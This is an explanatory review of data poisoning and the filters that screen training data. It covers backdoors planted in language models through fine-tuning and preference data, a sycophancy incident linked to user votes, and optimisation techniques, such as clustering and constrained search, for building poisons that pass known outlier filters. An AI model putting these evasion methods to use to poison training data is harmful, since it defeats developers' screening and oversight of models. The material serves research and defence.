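# Adaptive data poisons: whether poison built to pass a known filter keeps its effect

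## How training data is poisoned and how filters screen it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters some training examples, called poisons, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters, image classifiers and language models have since become targets. A common defence is to screen the data before training with a filter, a rule that scores each example for suspicion and discards those that score beyond a threshold.

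### Fine-tuning data and the people who supply it

Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples chosen to produce particular behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a response, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the responses are ideal answers written by people or existing models.

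Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response is better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual ways of training on such data. The first is to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical reward. The standard assumption is that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the responses' rewards and σ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. The language model is then trained to earn high rewards. The second way, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

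Outsiders supply much of this material. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks, was open to submissions from anyone. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers buy instruction data from vendors, who hire contractors or crowdworkers, often thousands of them, to work remotely with little supervision. Smaller developers download datasets from public repositories such as Hugging Face, often without checking them.

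Preference labels can come from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, and thinks the votes probably contributed. No attacker was involved in that case. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a deliberate attack in which the attacker could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. Training on those votes was enough to plant false facts in the model.

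### What a poison can look like

Whether a filter can catch poisoned data depends heavily on what the attacker can change. A contractor can write a whole instruction-response pair. For preference data, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a malicious annotator who can change only the label as the most realistic attacker. Flipping a label leaves the prompt and both responses unchanged, so a filter that scores only the text cannot detect it.

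Research on classifiers separates dirty-label poisons, which carry a wrong label, from clean-label poisons, whose label a human checker would accept. Wan and colleagues built both kinds for tasks such as judging whether a text is favourable. Their dirty-label poisons were hostile texts that mentioned a chosen name and were labelled "positive". Their clean-label poisons were favourable texts that mentioned the name, selected for their likely influence on the model. Clean-label poisons keep working even if the developer replaces the labels, but NIST notes that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisons. The distinction is less clear for free-form responses, because there may be no single correct answer. A product summary that ends by recommending a particular shop isn't false, and as Chaudhari and colleagues observe, a contractor could defend a slanted answer as creative variation.

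Many poisons plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or about 0.4% of the whole set) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they almost never complied. Later training on clean preference data reduced compliance with triggered requests to near zero, but when some of the preference data was also poisoned, the backdoor returned.

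Other poisons need no trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) made models include a chosen item, such as a country's name, in their answers whenever they performed a certain kind of task. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. In the configuration where the attack worked best, 11 of the 12 models tested did as the attacker wanted more than 70% of the time, but the average over all configurations was 38.8%.

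Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate more generally as the average, over the test inputs, of a success function F that gives each output a value between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). If a backdoored model complies with 450 of 500 harmful requests that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%. F differs between studies. Sun and colleagues searched the outputs for the planted words, whereas Sanderson and colleagues read the responses and judged whether they were harmful, so a 70% rate in one study doesn't describe the same damage as a 70% rate in the other.

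### Scores, thresholds and what a filter costs

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, described filters in a form that covers nearly all of them. The same three researchers spelled it out further in a second paper, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Write an example as (x, y), where x is the input and y the label or response. The filter computes a score s(x, y), higher for more suspicious examples, and compares it with a threshold τ. The examples that would pass form the feasible set:

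F = { (x, y) : s(x, y) < τ }

(This F is unrelated to the success function above.) The developer trains on the data inside the feasible set. The set contains every example that would pass the filter, including examples nobody has written yet, which are the ones that interest an attacker.

Defenders discard odd examples because they expect poison that resembles clean data to have little effect on the model, as Koh and colleagues explain. Effective poison would then have to differ from clean data somehow, and a filter could look for the difference. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about how models learn.

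Clean data also contain unusual examples, and the threshold determines how many of them a filter discards along with the poison. A filter's performance is measured by its recall, the fraction of the poisons that it removes, and its false positive rate, the fraction of the clean examples that it removes.

For example, a training set might contain 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisons, and a filter might discard the 500 with the highest scores. If 80 of those 500 are poisons, the filter's recall is 80/100, or 80%. The other 420, more than four in five of the discarded examples, are clean. The training set has 9,900 clean examples, so the false positive rate is 420/9,900, or about 4.2%. Discarding 500 examples at random would give both a recall and a false positive rate of about 5%, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

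In the same example, 20 poisons remain among 9,500 examples, a share of 0.2%, but the filter's 80% recall doesn't imply 80% less harm. Chaudhari and colleagues needed only 25 poisons, 0.25% of their training set, to make a model give slanted answers 69.4% of the time on the task they targeted. In the pre-training experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

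Developers have to set the threshold without knowing how many poisons there are. Koh and colleagues suggest discarding a fixed fraction, for instance the most anomalous 5% of each class. In a test on 100 poisons and 5,040 benign examples, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) set the cutoff to flag 2% of the data, which matches the true poison share, a number a real developer would not have. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combine images and text, tries to work out from the data how much to keep by checking where several rankings of the examples agree.

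### Three families of filter

Perplexity filters look for text that a language model finds unexpected. Let a text have n tokens, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probability that the model gave to each one after seeing those before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. This means the average uncertainty at each token is the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Inserting a stray token with probability 0.001, with the other probabilities unchanged, raises the perplexity to about 9.1. A perplexity filter uses this rise to detect a meaningless trigger in an ordinary sentence. But in a 100-token text with the same starting perplexity, the stray token raises it only from 2.8 to 3.0. Some filters therefore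 score smaller pieces. ONION, which Fendley and colleagues describe, looks for single words whose removal makes the text more fluent. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) scores texts chunk by chunk, though it screens documents that a model looks up rather than training data.

Developers also use perplexity for ordinary quality control, and may discard examples at both extremes. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project to train code-completion models, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. High perplexity is associated with errors, and low perplexity marks what the model has already learned. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reduce the average inside the exponential in the perplexity formula, taken over the tokens of a response given its instruction, so the model has little left to learn from a response it already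 predicts well.

Outlier detection looks for examples with unusual embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents an example, so that similar examples lie close together. Koh and colleagues tested several outlier scores on the features of simple classifiers, and the same scores can be applied directly to embeddings. One is the distance from an example to the centroid, or average position, of its class. Another is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A third measures how far an example lies outside the space spanned by the few directions along which the clean data vary most. The embedding may come from an existing model or from one already trained on the suspect data, in the hope that the poison has detectably changed that model's representations. A fluent text can be an outlier because the score depends on where the model places the text and need not depend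 on how predictable its words are.

Model judges are language models that read training examples and assess whether they are suspicious. A judge may return a plain yes or no, or a grade to which the developer applies a threshold. It can in principle detect problems that a statistical score misses, such as a well-written answer that is wrong or unusually favourable to one company. What it detects depends on what the developer tells it to look for. An informed judge is given a description of the attack and its aim, an advantage that developers seldom have in practice. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) includes a judge among the defences of a hypothetical laboratory that screens a 52,000-example instruction dataset before training.

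### Judging one example or the whole set

A per-example filter evaluates each example independently of the rest of the dataset. Examples include a judge that evaluates one pair at a time and a perplexity filter that uses a fixed threshold and a model trained on other data. A set-level filter looks for patterns across many examples. Activation Clustering, a method that NIST lists, groups training examples by their representations to try to separate the backdoored ones into their own cluster.

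Some poison is visible only across the whole dataset. One story that mentions a particular country is unremarkable, but it is suspicious if every story does. A filter that checks one story at a time misses this pattern.

Filters that compare examples with the whole training set can be skewed by the poisons, which are part of that set. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish fixed filters from data-dependent ones, where the attacker can change which points pass by adding data. A filter based on distance to a centroid is data-dependent even though it scores each example separately, because enough poison pulls the centroid towards itself. Koh and colleagues found a simpler trick against the nearest-neighbour score. They set k to 5, so an example counts as normal if five others lie close by. Six poisons in nearly the same spot therefore all count as normal, however far they are from everything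 else. A filter that searches for suspicious clusters should catch the same tight group easily, so which arrangement is safe for the attacker depends on which filter the developer runs.

An attacker may well know which filter is in use. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence fully, both because of the old security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy and because a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details. Testing a filter is therefore less informative when the attacks were designed without filters in mind. Koh and colleagues ran existing attacks on classifiers against five common filters and none got through, but most of the attacks' designers had not considered filters. An attacker who does consider them will choose poisons from the feasible set, the points that the filter accepts.

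If the defender is right that poison resembling clean data hardly changes the model, an attacker who makes poison pass the filter loses most of the attack's effect, and the filter has worked even if it never discards any poison. If the defender is wrong, the developer can conclude very little from a filter that finds no poison. NIST describes a trade-off between attack success and detectability, but mainly because filters work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data. That leaves open how much of the effect on the trained model remains when an attacker keeps the number of poisons fixed and reshapes each one to pass a known filter.

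## What stealth and potency mean, and how an attacker trades one for the other

Measuring what an attacker loses by reshaping poison requires measuring stealth and potency separately. Potency is how much effect the poison has. Stealth is how hard the poison is to tell from clean data, and it can only be measured against a particular test at a particular false positive rate. For a filter, a natural measure is the fraction of the poison that passes, which is one minus the filter's recall. Poison that looks exactly like clean data passes 95% of the time if the filter discards 5% of clean examples, but only half the time if the filter discards half of them.

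Many authors use the word more loosely. Fendley and colleagues found "stealthiness" used to describe poisons that are hard to detect, attacks that need few poisons, poisons with correct labels, and models that still perform well on clean inputs. They also distinguish input stealthiness, which concerns the poisoned data, from model stealthiness, which concerns the trained model, and a data filter tests only input stealthiness.

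Potency and surviving effect describe what the poison does. Let C be the clean data and P the poisons. Let B(D) measure the behaviour the attacker wants, such as a high error rate or a high attack success rate, in a model trained on dataset D, and let K(D) be the part of D that the filter keeps. Then

potency = B(C ∪ P) − B(C)

surviving effect = B(K(C ∪ P)) − B(C)

Potency is the change in the model when nobody filters the data. Surviving effect is the change in the model the developer trains after filtering. It includes any damage the filter does by discarding clean examples, which the developer can estimate by running the filter on clean data alone.

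In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which the more potent of two attacks was the less stealthy. They trained a linear spam classifier on 200 emails, with poison equal to 20% of that number. One attack, called optimal, adjusts the word features of each poison email step by step to raise the classifier's error as far as possible. The other flips the labels of randomly chosen training emails. The filter measures each email's distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted emails of the same class, and discards the email if that distance is larger than for 99% of trusted emails. On clean data the classifier's error was 11.2%.

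| Attack | Error without filter | Potency | Error with filter | Surviving effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 19.5% | 8.3 points | 11.6% | 0.4 points |
| Random label flips | 18.0% | 6.8 points | 14.9% | 3.7 points |

The optimal attack is more potent without a filter, but after filtering, the crude label flips do about nine times as much harm. The 0.4 points may be noise, since the error varied by more than that between random splits of the data. With a different filter, based on the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted email, the error was 11.4% both with no poison and with the full 20% of optimal poison, so the filter evidently removed all of it.

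On a second dataset, images of handwritten ones and sevens, the same attack kept some of its effect after filtering. It raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best filter brought the error back down to about 7%, still nearly double the clean rate.

### What the attacker knows

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) describes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows everything about the defender's model. One with limited knowledge collects similar data, trains a stand-in for the model, called a surrogate, and designs the attack against it. One with zero knowledge knows nothing about the model beforehand. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) instead divides knowledge by component, so an attacker may know the features and the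 learning algorithm but not the trained classifier.

A poisoning attacker described as having "perfect knowledge" doesn't always know about the filter. Paudice and colleagues' optimal attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm completely, but designs the poisons as if the developer would train on all the data without filtering it.

Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the filter, a standard assumption in security practice. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Claude Shannon's version, quoted in *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), is "the enemy knows the system". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They were writing about inputs that fool a finished model, but their reasoning fits filters equally well. A defence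 that withstands an informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one, but the reverse doesn't hold, so they regard a test against attackers unaware of the defence as a bare minimum.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. The spam filter's random sample of 20 trusted emails might qualify if the developer draws a new sample for every run. The decision to filter by distance would not qualify, because replacing it means designing another filter.

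Hiding a filter can still make an attacker's work harder. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts secrecy as one measure among many but objects to it as the main protection. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) argues that secrecy can be harmful. In its game-theoretic model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine for flaws. Closed systems take more effort to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward, and the malicious ones usually expect more. With enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. This result depends on outsiders who look for flaws and report them, so it may not apply to a company's private fine-tuning filter, which few well-meaning outsiders would examine even if they could.

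### Two ways to write the attacker's problem

The attacker chooses poisons, the developer trains on them, and the harm depends on the model that results. Evaluating a candidate poison exactly therefore means training a model with it. Let H be the harm measured in this way. Frederickson and colleagues add a penalty for looking unusual:

maximise H(x) − φ · Λ(x)

where x is the poison, Λ(x) measures how much of an outlier it is, and φ is a weight the attacker chooses. With φ = 0 the attacker cares only about damage, and as φ grows the best poison looks more and more ordinary. The alternative is to impose the filter as a constraint:

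maximise H(P) subject to every poison in P lying in the feasible set F

*TraceGuard* mentions both options, an added objective or an added constraint, as ways for attackers to suppress whatever feature a new detector relies on.

The penalty suits an attacker who doesn't know the filter's threshold. But the penalty increases gradually with suspicion, while a filter either keeps a point or removes it, so a poison just inside the threshold keeps its whole effect and one just outside loses all of it. The constraint captures this cutoff, but the attacker must know the filter or guess it well. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed practical ways to solve the constrained problem for linear classifiers.

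The two forms coincide if Λ is zero inside the feasible set and infinite outside it. Frederickson and colleagues used such a penalty in their experiments, which became infinite once the poison was farther from its nearest neighbour in the data than a limit set by the attacker. They also tried a smoother penalty based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. It worked badly because the k-th nearest neighbour switches abruptly from one example to another as the poison moves, and the search often got stuck.

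Frederickson and colleagues started with an existing attack on the lasso, a linear method that drops unhelpful features by setting their weights to zero. The attack was designed only to do damage. For each of three datasets (spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress), they made two poisons and mixed them with 40 genuine examples. Three of the four outlier detectors they tried ranked the poisons as the most suspicious examples on every dataset. Paudice and colleagues explain that with linear classifiers, moving a poison farther out can increase its influence without limit. An attacker who maximises damage therefore pushes each poison to the edge of the permitted range, where there is little clean data. When Frederickson and colleagues imposed the distance limit, the poisons in most cases no longer ranked first, and many fell well down the list.

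They used artificial data, two clouds of points with 50 clean examples in all, to measure how much that limit weakens the attack. With no filter, a single unrestricted poison cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that discarded points too far from their nearest neighbour, the best poison that passed cut accuracy to between 93.9% and 94.2%, depending on the threshold. Passing the filter therefore reduced the effect by roughly three quarters, though one example still lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. If the attacker overestimated the threshold, the filter removed the poison and the attack had no effect.

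### A trade-off measured in regression

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between damage and stealth more systematically, using regression models, which predict a number rather than a class. They used four datasets, on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use, and raised the poison share in steps from 0% to 45%. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the developer will use.

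The first of the attacker's two objectives is to maximise the model's squared error on held-out data. The second is to minimise a detectability risk R. An obvious choice would be to count a poison as safer the closer it lies to the regression line fitted to clean data, but a poison on that line does no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead draw two lines parallel to the clean one, a distance σ above and below it, where σ is the typical error of a clean example. R is the product of the poisons' losses relative to these two lines. For a single poison at a vertical distance r from the clean line, it works out as

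R = (r² − σ²)² / 4

The risk is zero when r = σ, so the safest poison is as far from the line as an ordinary clean example. At r = 3σ it has risen to 16σ⁴. The attacker then maximises

α · (model's error) − (1 − α) · R

At α = 1 the attack optimizes only for damage, and at α = 0.1 it optimizes mostly for stealth. The damage and risk terms have very different sizes, and at first the risk term dominated, so the poisons jumped from extreme outliers to ordinary-looking points as soon as α fell below 1. Rescaling both terms made the transition gradual.

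Without a defence, test error grew with α. Stealthier attacks were less potent, as in the earlier experiments. Small neural networks had larger errors than linear models under the same attack.

The defence TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the subset of examples with the smallest errors. SEVER removes examples whose gradients, the changes they would make to the model, are outliers. Huber regression keeps all the data but gives large errors less weight. Against the stealthiest attacks (α = 0.1), most of these defences left the model with a higher test error than no defence. Even against pure-damage attacks, some defences helped only when the poison share was below about 15%. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except appliances. The attacker had not designed the poisons for any of these defences, so keeping the choice of defence secret would have done very little to protect the developer.

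In a small artificial example, the poison points lay close to the clean points and pulled the fitted line towards themselves. Several clean points then had larger errors than the poison points, so TRIM discarded those clean points and kept all of the poison.

Two features of the experiment make the defences look somewhat worse than they might in practice. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had every defence that needs a rejection rate discard 40% of the data, whatever the true poison share. When only 5% of the data is poisoned, at least seven-eighths of the discarded points are clean. They also report each defence's gain as a percentage of the undefended error, which is fairly low under a stealthy attack, so a small absolute loss can look large. Neither feature explains the failures at high poison shares, where discarding 40% is about right.

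Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a prediction and a range of plausible values for each example, and discards examples outside that range. Poison that doesn't follow the clean pattern makes the data look noisier, so the range widens as the poison share grows. The developer doesn't have to guess that share in advance or supply trusted data. In an artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisons but began to miss them at a share of about 24%, while BayesClean still filtered them at 30%.

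On the real datasets, BayesClean did about as well as the other defences against small amounts of aggressive poison, and better than most once the share of poison passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that needs a small trusted dataset, also did well except on house prices. Neural networks were harder to defend, and trying to defend them sometimes made results worse.

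BayesClean's advantage appears when the share of poisoned data is around a hundred times the 0.25% that Chaudhari and colleagues used to slant a language model's answers. The tests used the same general-purpose attack on every defence, with no poison designed to beat BayesClean in particular, so by Carlini and colleagues' standard they are only a first test.

### Paying with more poisons, computing time or easier repair

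In Frederickson and colleagues' artificial example, the number of poisons was fixed at one, so the attacker gained stealth by weakening that poison. An attacker who can add more poisons may instead make each one weaker and keep the total effect. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think this is often the better choice. Their example is a network of identical sensors, where an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the others with almost no extra effort. For an attacker with a single contractor's account, adding poisons may be much harder.

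An attacker can also trade computing time for stealth. Finding the best poison in the regression problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues settled for approximate solutions. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) reports long runtimes in a related setting, where a language model answers questions from documents it looks up. Attackers who optimised planted documents for both effect and stealth succeeded at most 35% of the time, and 22.08% on average. That setting involves no training. The search may well be slower with training data, because the attacker also has to work out how each poison would change the model. But the attacker does this computing before submitting anything, and the extra time doesn't weaken the finished poison.

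*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studies how the number of poisons affects whether the developer notices a backdoor in the trained model and how easily the developer can remove it. The paper defines detection and removal as separate games.

In the detectability game, the developer trains one model on data with m poisons and another on clean data. A detector receives one of the two, chosen by coin toss, and has to say whether it is the poisoned one. It can use the model and a small set of trusted images, but not the training data. Lukas and Kerschbaum report the detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

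In the robustness game, the developer may filter the data, train a model, and then repair it with trusted images. The outcome is the repaired model's accuracy on clean images and its remaining attack success rate. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired if that rate is at most 5%, and allow the repair to lower accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

Most of the figures come from BadNets, an attack in which the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and labels them as the target class. In the clean-label version, the attacker stamps the patch only on images that already belong to that class. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small training images and ImageNet about 1.2 million larger ones. Effectiveness is the attack success rate before any repair.

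| Dataset | Attack | Poisons | Effectiveness | Detectability (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-label BadNets | 750 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 100 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 4,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

With five poisons on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked more than two thirds of the time and the detector did little better than chance. On ImageNet, an attack that was equally hard to detect hardly worked at all, and one that worked was almost always detectable. The ImageNet values are rough because they come from only three models per setting.

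The clean-label row shows why a claim of stealth has to name the test that the poison passes. Correct labels hide the poison from a person who checks labels, but the clean-label attack needed 150 times as many poisons as the five-image attack, produced a slightly weaker backdoor, and left a model that was much easier to identify as poisoned.

Using few poisons also makes the backdoor easier to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models by fine-tuning them on trusted images while pushing their internal representations away from those of the poisoned model. On CIFAR-10, with trusted data amounting to 1% of the training set, removing a backdoor planted with 10 poisons lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two for a backdoor planted with 2,000. The difference is modest, and it helps the developer only if they attempt a repair, possibly without any sign that the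 model needs one.

Lukas and Kerschbaum call the trade-off between detectability and robustness fundamental, but they tested particular attacks, which can't establish that every attack must face it. The number of poisons also wasn't the only thing that mattered. One attack with a specially computed trigger succeeded 46% of the time on ImageNet with a detectability of only 0.55, but repair with trusted data equal to 2.5% of the training set cut its success rate to 2%. They designed another attack to resist repair by splitting the trigger into pieces and putting one piece in each poison. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, but the detector easily found the models poisoned this way.

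All these detectability figures concern the trained model, not the training data. An AUC of 0.56 for five poisons doesn't imply that a data filter would miss the five images. They carry wrong labels and an identical patch, and a person who looked at them could spot both.

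## How much harm fits inside a known filter: the case of linear classifiers

A filter limits where an attacker can put a poison, and for simple models it is possible to calculate how much harm still fits within the limit. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the mean of some numbers. The clean numbers follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the filter discards every number farther than T from 0. The attacker adds poisons equal to a fraction e of the clean data and puts all of them just inside the cutoff, at T. The mean then moves by

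shift = eT / (1 + e)

With e = 0.03 and T = 3, the shift is 0.087. Without the filter, an attacker could move the mean any distance with a single large enough number, so the filter helps a lot. But it can't reduce the shift to zero without discarding everything.

Halving T to 1.5 halves the shift to 0.044, but it also discards about 13% of the clean numbers, compared with 0.3% at T = 3. The attacker can then double the poison to e = 0.06, which brings the shift back to 0.085. These figures slightly understate the shift at T = 1.5 because the formula counts the clean numbers that the filter discards. Leaving them out gives a shift of 0.050 with 3% poison and 0.097 with 6%.

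With many features, the cutoff has to be looser. If each example has 10,000 independent features of this kind, the small deviations add up, and a typical clean example lies about 100 from the mean (the square root of 10,000). A cutoff of 102 keeps nearly all the clean examples. But an attacker can put a poison's whole distance of 102 into one feature, where clean values rarely exceed 3. If such poisons make up 3% of the data, they move that feature's mean by about 3. A separate cutoff for each feature would catch these poisons, but the attacker could then give every feature an ordinary value of about 1, and the mean would still move by the same total distance. For this reason, Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem. For some natural distributions, including normal ones, even a perfect model of the clean data can't stop an attacker from skewing the average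 substantially.

### A limit on the worst case

Steinhardt and colleagues worked out a similar limit for linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the class +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. Write this total as θ·x, where θ is the list of weights. A support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier, chooses the weights that minimise the hinge loss:

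loss(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θ·x)

The loss is zero for an example that lies well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for a misclassified example. It grows without limit as an example moves farther onto the wrong side.

The attacker adds poisons equal to a fraction ε of the n clean examples, and the developer wants an upper limit on the test loss that covers every possible attack, including attacks nobody has invented. Steinhardt and colleagues make two assumptions. The dataset must be large enough that the average loss on clean training examples is close to the test loss, and discarding the outliers among the clean examples must hardly change the model. Since the loss is never negative, the loss on the clean examples can't exceed the loss on clean examples and poisons together. The worst test loss is therefore at most about

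M = max over poison sets in F of [ min over θ of (total loss of θ on clean data and poisons) / n ]

M is hard to calculate directly because the attacker chooses a whole set of poisons. But training finds the weights with the smallest total loss, so the total loss of any other θ is an upper limit. For a fixed θ, the worst set of poisons is easy to describe: it consists of copies of one example, the one in the feasible set F on which θ has the highest loss. For every θ, then,

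M ≤ (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example in F)

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in the feasible set. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so no attack can push the test error much above 11%. If the loss is 20 on some example in the feasible set, the limit is 0.65, which is nearly useless. A good certificate requires a model that fits the clean data well and isn't badly wrong anywhere in the feasible set.

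Steinhardt and colleagues search for such a model step by step. At each step they find the feasible example with the highest loss and adjust the weights to reduce the upper limit on M. The examples they find also form an actual attack, whose loss is a lower limit on M. For a fixed filter, the gap between the two limits shrinks as the dataset grows.

They tested two filters together. The sphere filter discards examples too far from the centroid of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two centroids, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart. At first they gave the developer the true centroids, which no real developer has, and set each cutoff at the 70th percentile of the clean data. The false positive rate is therefore at least 30%, and the certificate assumes that losing so many clean examples does little harm.

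With this filter, Steinhardt and colleagues certified useful limits on the error for two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish, represented by features from a neural network. Even with 30% poison, the certified limits were 7% and 10%, and no attack the researchers tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

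The difference comes from the shape of the data. Ones and sevens form two well-separated groups, so an image that passes the filter can't lie far on the wrong side of a good boundary. The IMDB data have 89,527 features, one for each word, and only 25,000 reviews. Most words have little to do with whether a review is favourable. Their features enlarge the feasible set without moving the two centroids farther apart, much as the extra features did in the example of the mean.

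A poor certificate doesn't prove that a dataset is vulnerable. On the text datasets, the upper limit on harm was far above what the best attack achieved, partly because the limit allows fractional word counts, which no real text can have. On IMDB, though, the attack itself did enough harm to show that the dataset is vulnerable.

In practice, developers have to estimate the centroids from data that already contain the poison. At poison levels up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a limit on the error for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. At 30%, an attack that put almost all its poison in one place shifted a centroid and rotated the slab, so points far outside the original feasible set passed the filter. The error on MNIST-1-7 rose to about 37%, more than five times the limit certified for true centroids.

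### Finding the strongest poison that passes

Koh and colleagues tried to design poisons that would pass all five filters a developer might use, because the attacker doesn't know which one the developer will choose. Each filter discards the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker can add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Filter | What raises suspicion | How the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
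| L2 (the sphere filter) | Distance from the class centroid | Explicit constraint |
| Slab | Distance from the centroid along the line between centroids | Explicit constraint |
| Loss | High loss under a model trained on all the data | Clustering, or a constraint on loss under a decoy model |
| SVD | Distance from the main directions of variation | Clustering |
| k-NN | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | Clustering |

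In this constrained form of the attacker's problem, the attacker chooses poisons from the feasible set (the outer level) and the developer trains on them (the inner level). Koh and colleagues simplify the problem by calculating the centroids from clean data alone, which is reasonable because 3% of poison hardly moves them. They also plan the attack as if the filter discarded no clean data, although in the tests it does discard some.

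Clustering helps poisons evade the filters that a few points can strongly affect. A tight group passes the k-NN filter for the reason given earlier. It also pulls the main directions of variation towards itself, which makes its members less unusual by the SVD filter's measure. Training reduces the total loss more by fitting fifty poisons in one place than by fitting a single isolated one, so clustered poisons tend to have lower loss and pass the loss filter more easily.

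Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poisons doesn't have to make them less potent against two-class SVMs and logistic regression (a similar linear classifier with a smoother loss). If some set of poisons inside a fixed feasible set leads training to a particular model, then a set of the same size or smaller, with only two distinct points, one for each class, leads to the same model. Each point is repeated as often as necessary, and the exact result may require fractional copies.

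The proof for the SVM starts from the fact that training ends at the weights where the gradients of all the examples and of the penalty on large weights sum to zero. The poisons affect this balance only through the sum of their gradients, so any other set with the same sum produces the same model. Under the hinge loss, a poison with y θ·x below 1 contributes −y x, and one with y θ·x above 1 contributes nothing. Ten contributing poisons of the same class therefore have the same sum as ten copies of their average. The average passes the filter if the feasible set for that class is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The feasible sets of the L2, slab, loss and SVD filters are convex, and the k-NN filter accepts the repeated points anyway.

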